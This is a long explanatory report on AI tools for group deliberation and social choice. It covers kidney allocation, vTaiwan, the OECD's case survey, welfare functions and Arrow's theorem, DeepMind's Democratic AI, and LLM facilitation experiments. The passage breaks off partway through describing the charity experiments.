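# AI in Group Deliberation and Social Choice: Serving the Whole Community and Preventing Capture

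## What these systems are and who is involved

A collective decision support system is software that helps a group discuss, compare or combine views before making a decision. People or institutions still make the decision. City councils use it to sort residents' comments on planning rules, and governments have used it to look for agreement on disputed laws. The newer systems rely on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and predict responses in ordinary language.

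These systems draw on two older subjects, deliberation and social choice. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others and may change their minds before deciding. Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice. Different rules can produce different results from the same preferences. Suppose ten residents must choose between a park, a library and a car park. Four rank them park, library, car park; three rank them library, car park, park; and three rank them car park, library, park. If the option with the most first places wins, the town gets a park. If the winner is the option that beats each rival in a head-to-head vote, the town gets a library, by six votes to four against the park and seven to three against the car park. Any tool that combines opinions contains a rule of this kind, though it is often less visible.

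### The American kidney rules

When a donated kidney becomes available in the United States, software ranks the patients who might receive it. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that runs the system, began rewriting the ranking rules in 2003, as Stanford HAI recounts in *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The old rules sometimes gave a young donor's kidney to someone with few years left to live. The first idea for replacing them was to maximise the total years of life that patients gained from transplants.

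Many doctors liked this because it counted every year of life equally, but it met objections at the public meetings. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson, who wrote a history of the redesign, explains that strict maximising would have shut out many older patients. It would also have counted against people whose health had suffered from poor access to care, a serious concern because kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. One patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that the plan penalised years of healthy living, since good habits had delayed the need for a transplant until old age. A later proposal, which relied openly on age, conflicted with federal law against age discrimination. The final compromise gave the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest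 patients and left everyone on the waiting list with some chance of a transplant.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) praise the process but say it had one serious limitation, which was that it took 20 years. That figure looks too high, because the new rules took effect in December 2014, about eleven years after the work began. Data & Society, a research institute, also gives the length as "more than a decade". Eleven years is still slow enough to make a case for better tools.

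The ranking software comes close to automated decision-making because it applies fixed rules to individual patients, and no group debates who gets each kidney. Collective decision support would help people debate what the rules should be. The boundary between the two is blurry, though. Robinson gives the example of software that scores how dangerous an arrested person is. A judge formally decides who waits in jail, but the score may shape the decision. A summary of public opinion could influence a minister in the same way. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should support deliberation and never reach conclusions on people's behalf. But condensing ten thousand comments into five themes already involves some judgements about what matters.

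### From the question to the decision

A convener is the body that starts a process, sets the question and receives the result. In late 2024 the civil society organisation Healthy Democracy and its partners asked residents of Deschutes County, Oregon, what the priorities should be for preventing and ending youth homelessness. The OECD describes the case in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026). Healthy Democracy wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30 delegates to reflect the county's population. A small group like this that deliberates on a public question is called a mini-public, and its members are usually chosen by lot to resemble the population.

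The delegates spent two weekends learning about and discussing homelessness. Facilitators, who had no vote, guided the discussion. They used a platform from the non-profit Cortico that transcribed the conversations, identified themes and helped with written material. The delegates finished with 23 recommendations, which had more than 77% approval. In other processes, people submit written opinions instead of talking, and a human or AI mediator drafts text meant to win wide agreement. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known AI example.

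An institution may or may not then act on the result. Decisions ultimately stay with elected representatives, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) puts it, and those representatives change. In the spring of 2016, about 450 Taiwanese citizens used the online consultation platform vTaiwan to work on a four-year deadlock over internet alcohol sales. Within weeks they agreed to limit sales to a handful of sellers, require payment by credit card, and have buyers collect their orders at convenience stores, where children would have difficulty getting alcohol. The government put these limits into a draft bill by late April. A new administration took office that year and withdrew every pending bill, and according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the alcohol bill never reappeared.

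### Who can influence what

The convener has the widest influence and exercises much of it before anyone speaks. It words the question, decides whom to invite and chooses whether to respond to the result. It also determines what people pay attention to. In the kidney debate, most of the argument was about equity between patients. Few people looked at the boundaries of the areas within which hospitals shared organs, although waiting times varied as much as twentyfold between areas. The organ network redrew its boundaries only after a New York lung patient sued in 2017.

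The toolmaker is the organisation that builds or runs the AI system. It chooses the model, the rule for combining views and what appears on the screen. These choices can be hard for outsiders to see. In tests, Consult, the British government's AI tool for extracting themes from consultation responses, did well at identifying themes but poorly at detecting which ones were missing, and the analysts wanted more control over particular steps. An official who reads only the dashboard would have no reason to suspect that a theme was missing. Sometimes one body is both convener and toolmaker, which removes a possible check. In the transplant system, by contrast, one organisation allocates the organs and a separate one, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, analyses the results.

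Participants supply the opinions and reasons, and they can reject a draft they dislike. How fully they can take part depends on their time, confidence and skill. *The Join platform & vTaiwan* (2022), published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that works on democratic reform, notes that educated people who are comfortable with technology have an advantage on vTaiwan.

People who are affected by a decision but absent from the process usually outnumber everyone else involved, and they have no direct influence on it. They depend on a fair sample, on participants who think of them, and afterwards on elections and courts. In the kidney case, some of the worst-placed patients never reached the waiting list. Transplant centres risk closure if their success rates fall, so they have a reason to turn away patients who have no one at home to help with recovery or who may miss check-ups.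 A ranking rule can't help these patients, however fair it is to those on the list. Community welfare, meaning how well a decision serves everyone it affects, has to include them. Capture, in which a process serves its controllers or the best-organised groups at the wider community's expense, can happen even when every participant is content.

### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, a political scientist, argues that three democratic goals conflict: mass participation, political equality (every voice counts the same) and real deliberation. Familiar institutions achieve two of them but not the third. A national election includes millions of people on equal terms, but most voters have little reason to study the issues because a single ballot almost never changes the outcome. An open online forum allows any number of people to debate, but it attracts those with spare time or a cause, and organised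 interests can dominate. A mini-public chosen by lot deliberates on equal terms but excludes nearly everyone.

Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in small groups. The usual objection was the expense. Research cited by the OECD suggests that the ideal size for a facilitated group is 6 to 12 people. In groups of eight, a million citizens would need 125,000 facilitators, and someone would still have to read what the groups produced. Citizens' assemblies, the larger kind of mini-public, typically have only 50 to 200 members.

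Enríquez and colleagues point to three jobs that AI can do at little cost per extra participant: prompting people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic, summarizing and grouping thousands of contributions, and keeping discussion civil and evenly shared. Each replaces staff hours with computing, and the price of running an AI model of a given quality has been falling by roughly a factor of ten each year.

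This argument is convincing about staff costs, but it applies much less to the participants' own time, which was a large part of the problem Fishkin raised. Enríquez and colleagues accept this limitation. They hold that deliberation is inherently slow, and that AI should make information easier to reach without hurrying people's thinking. Cheaper software also does not make volunteers representative.

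In Germany's Forum Against Fakes, a 2024 process on disinformation, deliberation and mass participation mostly involved different people. The Bertelsmann Stiftung convened the forum with the Federal Ministry of the Interior, and the civic technology organisation Make.org built the online platform. An assembly of 120 citizens chosen by lot deliberated, while nearly 424,000 people took part online. The OECD reports some 3,300 online proposals and comments and 1.5 million votes, which is fewer than one written contribution for every hundred online participants and, on average, between three and four votes each. The online public could suggest themes, comment on the assembly's provisional recommendations and vote on the final ones, which is a good deal more say than most citizens get.

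### From meeting software to language models

The idea of software for group decisions goes back to the 1970s, according to *History and Future Development of Group Support Systems*, and in 1987 researchers at the universities of Minnesota and Arizona each developed a system. In an early definition for the field, DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987), in *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, described such a system as a combination of communication, computing and decision support technologies that helps a group formulate and solve unstructured problems. They divided systems into three levels by how far the software intervenes in the group's decision process, and expected research to move from simple menus of features towards elaborate rules for guiding a group. Much of the demand came from organisations that wanted better meetings, so the public outside those organisations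 was not yet much of a concern.

vTaiwan took such tools into lawmaking. Civic technologists from a community called g0v built it after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. Its best-known case, in 2015, concerned the ride-hailing company Uber. Facilitators first defined the topic and sought out drivers, taxi firms and officials. More than 4,500 people then voted on 145 opinions through Polis, software that groups participants by how they vote on short comments. A camp for Uber and a larger one against it appeared, but as each side looked for support it began to post comments on matters such as passenger safety and insurance, and seven comments ended with almost universal approval. A public meeting refined the results, and the government adopted new regulations along the same lines.

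By its own count, vTaiwan had almost stopped growing by 2023. Its website claimed in August 2018 that 80% of 26 cases had led to decisive government action, and more than five years later its *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) listed "more than 28" cases with the same success rate. Volunteers now run the platform without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. Taiwan's government remains interested in the approach, and its digital ministry describes in *Alignment Assemblies* how it has used public deliberation since 2023 to help steer the development of AI.

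Polis works from votes, and Tessler and colleagues point out that tools of its generation have a limited ability to process what people write. LLMs can also work with people's reasons, so developers now use them to summarise, translate, facilitate and draft. Adoption among the established platforms has been uneven. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) compared seven deliberation platforms and found no AI in four of them. One of the four was Consul, the software behind Madrid's participation site, whose developers were planning to add AI. Two of the three platforms that used AI were De Liddo and her colleagues' own.

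### How governments use AI for participation today

The broadest recent survey is the OECD's 2026 report, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung helped conceive and fund. It covers 50 cases in 22 countries and sorts them into nine kinds of use. The categories overlap, and a single platform often combines several.

| Kind of use | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information development | Drafts material and adapts it for different readers | Swindon, UK, turns technical documents into an easy-to-read format |
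| Sense-making | Groups and analyses large amounts of text | Cambridge, UK, analysed residents' comments on a neighbourhood design code |
| Translation | Lets people take part in their own language | The Conference on the Future of Europe took contributions in 24 languages |
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and text into speech | Lugano, Switzerland, collected about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles |
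| Virtual assistance | Answers questions about how to take part | Bogotá's chatbot Chatico works through WhatsApp |
| Moderation | Filters spam, hate speech and coordinated fakes | The Slovak president's office screened its social media accounts |
| Facilitation | Guides live discussion | An online assembly of 514 Chileans used software to share out speaking time |
| Simulation | Pictures possible outcomes | Helsinki residents redesigned three streets with an image generator |
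| Participation architecture | Shapes a whole platform around constructive exchange | More than 18,000 people joined a national consultation in Finland on Polis |

Sense-making, virtual assistance and translation were the most common uses. All three can make an ordinary consultation cheaper or easier to use without changing its structure much. The saving can be large, because a British consultation that draws 30,000 responses needs, on average, 25 analysts for three months. The OECD sees the most active experimentation in live facilitation and deliberation at scale, the uses that bear most directly on Fishkin's trilemma. Local governments lead adoption, most of which is still ad hoc or at the pilot stage.

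The OECD collected its cases by desk research and warns that the findings do not generalise to all uses of AI in participation. Desk research probably finds projects that somebody wanted to publicise more readily than ones that a city quietly dropped, so the cases are better evidence of variety than of success. The OECD also thinks no digital tool can fix the weak link between what participants say and what governments do. In its 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation.

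## What it would mean to serve the whole community

Even a government that wanted to act on everything its residents said would find that they ask for incompatible things, so it would have to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Economists express this decision as a social welfare function, a formula that scores an option by combining how good it is for each person. Data alone cannot settle which formula to use, because any choice requires a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) points out.

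The judgement can be part of an ordinary-looking calculation. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimated how much weight each stakeholder gave to different features of an outcome, scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, and averaged them. It shows that optimising for this average is the same as maximising the sum of the stakeholders' scaled utilities (utility is the economist's word for how good an outcome is for someone). Averaging is not a neutral choice, because another way of combining the same answers could have led to a different transplant policy.

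### One town, three formulas

Suppose a town can afford one of three plans. The numbers show how much each plan would benefit each resident compared with doing nothing. We assume for now that a point means the same amount of welfare for every resident.

| | Northern (60 people) | Southern (30 people) | Riverside (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Plan B | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Plan C | 5 | 5 | 6 |

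Write u₁ for the benefit to the first resident, u₂ for the second, and so on up to uₙ. The utilitarian rule adds the benefits:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Plan A scores 730, plan B 690 and plan C 510, so A wins. The Nash rule, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

With a hundred residents the product is enormous, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the benefits, which ranks the plans in the same order. The sums are about 179.7 for A, 190.1 for B and 162.8 for C, so B ranks first. A sum of logarithms depends on the proportional change in each person's benefit. Switching from A to B reduces each northern resident's benefit by 30%, but it doubles the benefit to each southern resident and triples it for those by the river.

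The maximin rule looks only at whoever does worst:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The minimum is 1 under A, 3 under B and 5 under C, so C wins. A majority vote would pick A, since the 60 northern residents all like it best.

These three formulas belong to one family. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a single number, γ, to set how strongly a formula penalizes inequality. Setting γ to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the Nash rule, and infinity gives maximin. The usual version adds up u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for each person's benefit u, or log u when γ = 1. With this version, Plan A wins in the town when γ is below about 0.44, B wins from there to about 4.9, and C wins above that. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses an equivalent family and extends it past the sum to "maximax", which counts only the best-off person. Maximax largely represents unfairness, and the paper includes it mainly because it is a special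 case of the same formula.

### Arguments for and against each rule

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for the sum. In the first, a person chooses a plan without knowing which resident they will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. Plan A offers an expected benefit of 7.3, B 6.9 and C 5.1. These are the utilitarian totals divided by 100, so anyone who maximises expected benefit will rank the plans in the same order as their totals.

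*Measure of Morality* (2025) restates Harsanyi's second argument, which is a theorem. The theorem assumes that every individual chooses rationally under risk, by maximising expected utility, and that society also ranks risky options by expected utility. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the ranking is also impartial between people, the weights are equal.

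The second assumption, that society should handle risk as an individual does, is open to doubt. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin and giving it to the first patient produce the same expected total, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in the 1960s. A more common complaint is that the sum doesn't reflect who gets what. Plan A would still win if it left each riverside resident two points *worse* off than today, because the total would be 700. Utilitarians can answer that maximising the sum already favours the poor in most practical cases, since a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That is a good answer about money, but it doesn't help the riverside residents, because the points in the table already measure welfare.

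The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, but denied that they could treat it as a lottery with known odds. They would be choosing once, for their whole lives, and some of the possible results would be intolerable. Rawls thought they would therefore secure the best available position for the worst-off. The difficulty is how much everybody else can lose as a result. Moving the town from B to C gives the riverside residents 30 points in total and takes 210 from the other 90 people. C would still win if it gave each riverside resident 3.01 points instead of 6. Rawls proposed the principle for a society's basic institutions and for things like income and opportunity, so using it to rank individual policies, or draft statements in a piece of software, goes further than he did.

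The Nash rule is a compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Adding the values ranks the options equally. The Nash rule multiplies the values and prefers the first, since 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. But multiplying has an odd result when a value is zero. If plan A were worth nothing to one resident, its product would be zero, and A would lose to any plan worth even a little to everyone.

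In this town, plan B seems the most defensible choice on behalf of everyone. Its total is within 6% of the highest, and it ranks first under a wide range of attitudes to inequality. With some other numbers, there would be no such middle option.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

So far a point has meant the same thing for everyone. Suppose instead that the riverside residents report benefits five times larger, perhaps because they read the scale differently. The sums become 770 for A, 810 for B and 750 for C, so B now has the largest sum. The Nash choice does not change, because multiplying one group's numbers by five multiplies every plan's product by the same factor. Maximin moves from C to B, since the riverside residents are no longer close to being the worst-off.

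| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Choice at first | Choice after the fivefold reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The size of gains and losses | A | B |
| Nash | Nothing, but each person needs a benchmark | B | B |
| Maximin | Who is worse off than whom | C | B |
| Majority vote | Nothing | A | A |

Amartya Sen showed that the comparisons one is willing to make between people's utilities determine which rules for collective choice are possible. According to the announcement of his 1998 Nobel Prize, earlier theorists had avoided such comparisons, which also kept them from saying anything useful about inequality. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns Sen's result into a procedure for engineers who automate the sharing of resources such as water or grid capacity. The engineer first decides which comparisons are justified, then picks a formula that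 relies on no others, and publishes both decisions. People who convene deliberations or build tools for them could do the same.

Comparisons do not have to be exact to be useful. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, few people doubt that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, though nobody can put a number on it. In the town, if a riverside point is worth k ordinary points, the sum picks A when k is below 3, B when it is between 3 and 7, and C when it is above 7, so the council needs only a rough idea of k. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) supports using the sum by proving that, once differences in utility are comparable between people, standard conditions on a fair ranking lead to the utilitarian sum.

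The Nash rule avoids these comparisons but measures everyone's benefit against a benchmark, which can be abused. Suppose the council announces that if no plan passes it will close the southern bus route, leaving each southern resident 10 points worse off. Measured from that outcome, every southern figure in the table rises by 10, so the threat changes the Nash choice from B, the southern residents' favourite plan, to A. The utilitarian choice would stay the same, since every plan's total rises by the same 300 points.

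Hall and colleagues show how dealing with these problems by rescaling everyone's scores to a common scale can go wrong. Suppose the town sets each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and A beats B by 60 to 58. Now add a plan D that is worth nothing to northern residents and is no better than A for the others. D becomes the new 0 for northern residents, which moves B closer to A on their scale, and B now wins by 76 to 60. A convener could therefore change the winner by adding an option nobody wants, which is one form of the agenda control that a later section examines.

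Some ways of collecting opinions also leave out information that a formula needs. Many AI systems learn from people's choices between two texts. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one such choice, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps, because each text wins half the time in both cases. A rule that favours broadly acceptable texts therefore needs more than one choice from each person, and two are enough under fairly mild assumptions.

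### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A system could avoid the awkwardness of comparing welfare by asking people only to rank the options, but two theorems limit what it can achieve with rankings alone.

Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. It concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings, from a finite group of at least two people, and return a group ranking that covers all the options and contains no cycles. When there are at least three options, no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

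- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks x above y, the group ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y against each other.
- **No dictator:** there is no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.

The earlier vote between a park, a library and a car park shows how the familiar rule of counting first choices fails. The park wins, but if the car park drops off the ballot, its three supporters move to the library, which then wins even though nobody has changed their mind about parks or libraries. Comparing options in pairs avoids this, but it can produce a cycle in which a majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x.

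Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the second theorem in the 1970s. It applies to rules that pick a single winner for every possible set of rankings, without using chance, and that allow at least three options to win. If no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular person's favourite among the possible winners always wins. In the first-place vote, the car park's supporters could see that their option was losing and falsely rank the library first to avoid the park, which they liked least.

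Neither theorem makes group decisions arbitrary or hopeless. Arrow's shows that no method based on rankings has all of these properties in every possible case. It doesn't show that all methods are equally bad, or that a given one will fail in a given town. With only two options, majority voting satisfies Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie, though whoever chose the options has already had a lot of influence. The problems can also be avoided when people agree on how to order the options along a scale. If residents are choosing the size of a budget and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats every other amount in a head-to-head majority vote, and no one gains by misreporting theirs. Sen argues in *Social choice and social welfare* that Arrow's result and the research that followed have strengthened rational thinking about collective decisions,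 which seems right.

Richer information helps with Arrow's problem only if it allows comparisons between people. Hall and colleagues note that detailed scores are not enough. When each person's scale is private, conditions like Arrow's still allow only dictatorships, unless the rule also uses a benchmark, as Nash's does. When gains can be compared across people, the conditions allow a rule that adds them up.

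The problem of strategic answers is harder to avoid, because Gibbard's proof also covers procedures that ask for scores. Suppose the town adds up the scores and the riverside residents exaggerate theirs tenfold. The totals become 820, 960 and 1,050, and plan C, the riverside residents' favourite, wins. The Nash rule is less vulnerable to exaggeration here, but they could still win by claiming that C was worth more than about 33 times as much to them as either alternative. We cannot tell from the theorem how often people will try this. They usually need a fair idea of how everyone else will answer to lie successfully.

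AI systems for group deliberation involve the same choices. Tessler and colleagues report that a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine tested several welfare functions, from a utilitarian one to a Rawlsian one that counted only the most dissenting participant. They question whether one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's, and warn that people could gain by dramatically overstating theirs. The Habermas Machine combines predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method. This removes the incentive to overstate strength of preference, though participants can still write misleading opinions, and the system loses any direct measure of who has most at stake. The University of Waterloo thesis *Deliberative Machines* returns to welfare functions, using Nash and egalitarian ones to generate consensus statements.

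### When preferences and welfare come apart

The figures in the town table most likely came from asking people. What people say they want is good evidence of their welfare, but the two can differ.

Poor information is the simplest cause. If plan A would raise the risk of flooding and the leaflet does not mention this, the riverside residents will score the plan too highly, and even a perfect formula for combining scores will not correct the mistake. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of the Habermas Machine deliberately left this problem aside and concentrated on combining opinions fairly. Citizens' assemblies deal with it by hearing experts before they decide. An AI assistant might do something similar for much larger groups, but it can also steer people toward a conclusion by choosing which facts to present.

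Sen stressed a less obvious cause, which is that people who have long lived with hardship may adjust their hopes to what seems attainable. Riverside residents whose streets have flooded for thirty years may report that they are fairly content and ask for very little. The sum would then give them little weight *because* they have been badly treated. Maximin could miss them too, since by their own reports they might not be the worst-off. More discussion does not necessarily help if none of the participants expect anything better.

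The totals also leave out affected people whom no one asked. If plan A sent floodwater to a village downstream and 21 villagers each lost two points, A's total would fall to 688 and B would win, but the villagers have no vote in the town. Future residents are even harder to include, because nobody can ask them what they want and today's decisions partly determine how many of them there will be.

Preferences can also reflect more than a person's own welfare. A northern resident might support plan C out of concern for the people by the river. If the system records that support as a personal benefit, it counts the riverside residents' interests twice, once through their own answers and once through the northern resident's.

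One reply is that only participants may say what is good for them. They know their own lives better than officials do, and deciding for oneself is valuable even when one decides badly. A convener that may correct people's preferences can also replace them with its own and call the result welfare. Objective measures, such as flood depth or travel time, have a similar weakness. Hall and colleagues point out that people cannot misreport such measures, but the result may be fair only according to the designer's model of what people care about.

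This reply is a strong argument against overruling participants on matters that mainly concern themselves. But it doesn't give them authority over the village downstream or justify withholding information about floods. It would be sensible to give people better information before they answer, leave their answers unchanged, and estimate the effects on absent people separately and in public. This would not solve the problem of adapted preferences. The best response to that may be to show people what similar places have obtained and ask them again.

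Deliberative democrats object to adding up benefits at all. They hold that a decision is legitimate when people have exchanged reasons on fair terms and the better argument has prevailed, whatever the total benefit. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, stress that people's preferences may change as they deliberate, which a system that merely combines existing preferences can't allow for. The kidney patient who complained that the plan penalised healthy living was offering a reason of this kind, a claim about what patients deserved, and it would have had the same force whether it came from one patient or a thousand.

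This seems right about how a group should reach its views, but it is less helpful when time runs out and people still disagree. Sætra and colleagues themselves mention the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that some conflicts cannot and should not be reconciled. At that point the group has to vote or compromise, so it again needs a rule for combining views. People who argue well also tend to have an advantage in deliberation. A welfare calculation can serve as a check, because it may show that an agreement everyone found reasonable leaves one group with almost nothing.

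### Democratic AI and what followed

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a welfare function themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. They argued that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, so the public should set the goal.

Their experiment used an investment game for four players. In each round, one "head" player received 10 coins and the three "tail" players each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. The strict egalitarian rule gave everyone an equal share, the libertarian rule paid players in proportion to what they put in, and the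 liberal egalitarian rule paid them according to the *fraction* of their own coins they contributed.

Training with live players would have cost too much, so the team first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. These virtual players voted according to the size of their payouts relative to the coins they started with, and the AI adjusted its rule to win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule before voting. Each rule's chance of being used in a bonus round equalled its share of the group's votes, so no one had a reason to vote dishonestly.

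The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. Under the most unequal endowments, it won only 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule won 62.4% of votes against these referees.

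The winning rule paid people largely according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who had started with less, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The method clearly worked as a way of finding a popular compromise.

Popularity is still a poor stand-in for welfare, because a vote shows which rule someone prefers but not how much they gain or lose by it. A system trained to win votes in the example town would pick plan A even if it flooded every riverside home. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" but think it less acute in their game, where the disadvantaged players were the majority. The game also protected its minority, because the head player could hurt the others by withdrawing. Many real decisions offer no such protection, and ten people by a river usually couldn't hurt the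 majority this way. In the game, a second AI system, which the team trained on perfectly self-interested virtual players, learned to pay mainly the three tail players when endowments were unequal. The head player soon stopped contributing, everyone suffered, and 57.2% of participants preferred the original AI's rule.

Sætra and colleagues wrote their commentary partly in response to this study, which they described as experimental economics combined with machine learning. They objected to the word "democratic" because democracy also involves leadership, organisations and deliberation. Their objection to the label is fair, but Koster and colleagues had presented their work as a research method and explicitly rejected government by AI.

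The follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), changed the goal from votes to total earnings, the utilitarian sum. An AI planner handed out resources from a shared pool to four people, who chose how much to return so that the pool could grow again. Equal handouts usually ended with an empty pool. Handouts in proportion to past returns pushed some players out of the game for good. When people returned nothing, the AI planner cut them off briefly, then made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full. Groups under the AI planner earned about 150% more than those under the best of the simple rules the team first tried.

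The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that approximated the planner's main patterns. Players earned more in total under an improved version of the planner than under the simple rule, but earnings were less equal. The players, who had real money at stake, clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The comparison is imperfect because they had read a full explanation of the simple rule but only a statement of the planner's goal. Still, people may reasonably want to understand the rule that governs them, and total earnings don't measure whether they do.

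Later work has extended the approach without settling what the goal should be. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only with their neighbours in a network. In their review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) accept that researchers still have to decide whom to sample and which welfare function to use. They describe the AI Economist, a simulation designed to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, which produced tax rates of up to 80% on people with *lower* incomes. Few voters would accept such a policy, and the simulation's makers presumably did not expect it from a goal that included equality. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training AI on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, and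 hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

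## AI that facilitates live discussion

Professional facilitators are expensive. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found that the middle half of 316 American meeting facilitators listed in an online directory charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day. An LLM can follow thousands of text chats at once for far less. If it can also keep a discussion fair and thoughtful, many more people could work towards agreement by talking, as Tacchetti and colleagues hoped. But facilitators influence what people focus on, so an AI facilitator might also change what groups decide.

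### How an AI facilitator works

An AI facilitator works in a loop. Software sends the language model the transcript so far and instructions about its role. The model fills in a short form with its assessment of the discussion, a yes or no on whether to speak, and a draft message. If the answer is yes, the software posts the message in the chat. People reply, and the loop starts again with the longer transcript.

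Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, used this design at Google DeepMind with groups dividing a donation between charities. They told the model to wait for a few participant messages before posting again and to stay silent if unsure. One version of the facilitator summarised where people agreed and differed, and could suggest a next step but not a way to divide the money. The other, principles-based version looked for six common problems and had a matching response for each. The table shows how often it detected these problems in 225 five-minute discussions.

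| What the model detected | Usual response | Times |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | Stay silent | 1,295 |
| Agreement that came too soon or without reasons | Check that everyone really agrees | 636 |
| People giving reasons but ignoring each other's | Invite them to respond to one another | 380 |
| One or two people dominating | Invite the quiet person to speak | 277 |
| A deadlock between two options | Explore a compromise | 253 |
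| Little effort or interest | Ask for a brief reason | 84 |
| Talk drifting off the topic | Return to the decision | 52 |

The facilitator posted about four messages per discussion, or about 880 in total, so it often posted nothing even after detecting a problem. Whoever writes the list of problems to detect decides what counts as a good discussion. Here quick agreement counted as a warning sign, but a convener in a hurry could just as easily instruct the model to encourage it.

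Some designers prefer to have no facilitator character. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a video platform they built at Stanford for deliberative polls. Fishkin developed this method, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, usually in rooms of 8 to 15.

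Anyone who wants to speak on the platform joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds. The software prompts the whole room after 20 seconds of silence, and privately prompts anyone who has not spoken for about three minutes. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic. If the software detects abusive language, it alerts a human supervisor, who decides what to do. The software never summarises the discussion, in keeping with Stanford's instructions that human moderators avoid rephrasing what people say.

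Leaving out summaries removes one possible source of steering, meaning a shift in the group's decision caused by the tool rather than by the participants' own reasons. Other possible sources remain, including the private prompts. Some of these quote whichever argument on the organisers' list has been discussed least, which gives listed arguments repeated chances to be discussed but doesn't help arguments the organisers left off.

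The Stanford platform seems able to work without a human moderator. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues cite, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate with a human moderator, either in person or by ordinary video call, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted similarly in all three conditions. In their chapter, Gelauff and colleagues describe the platform but do not measure whether its prompts make speaking time more equal, although the software skips some prompts at random so that researchers can study their effect.

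### The charity experiments

Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments in November 2025 with 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice. Participants worked in groups of three and helped decide how to split a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a sum among three of the charities, discussed the split for five minutes in a text chat, and then privately divided the sum again. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the real money went.

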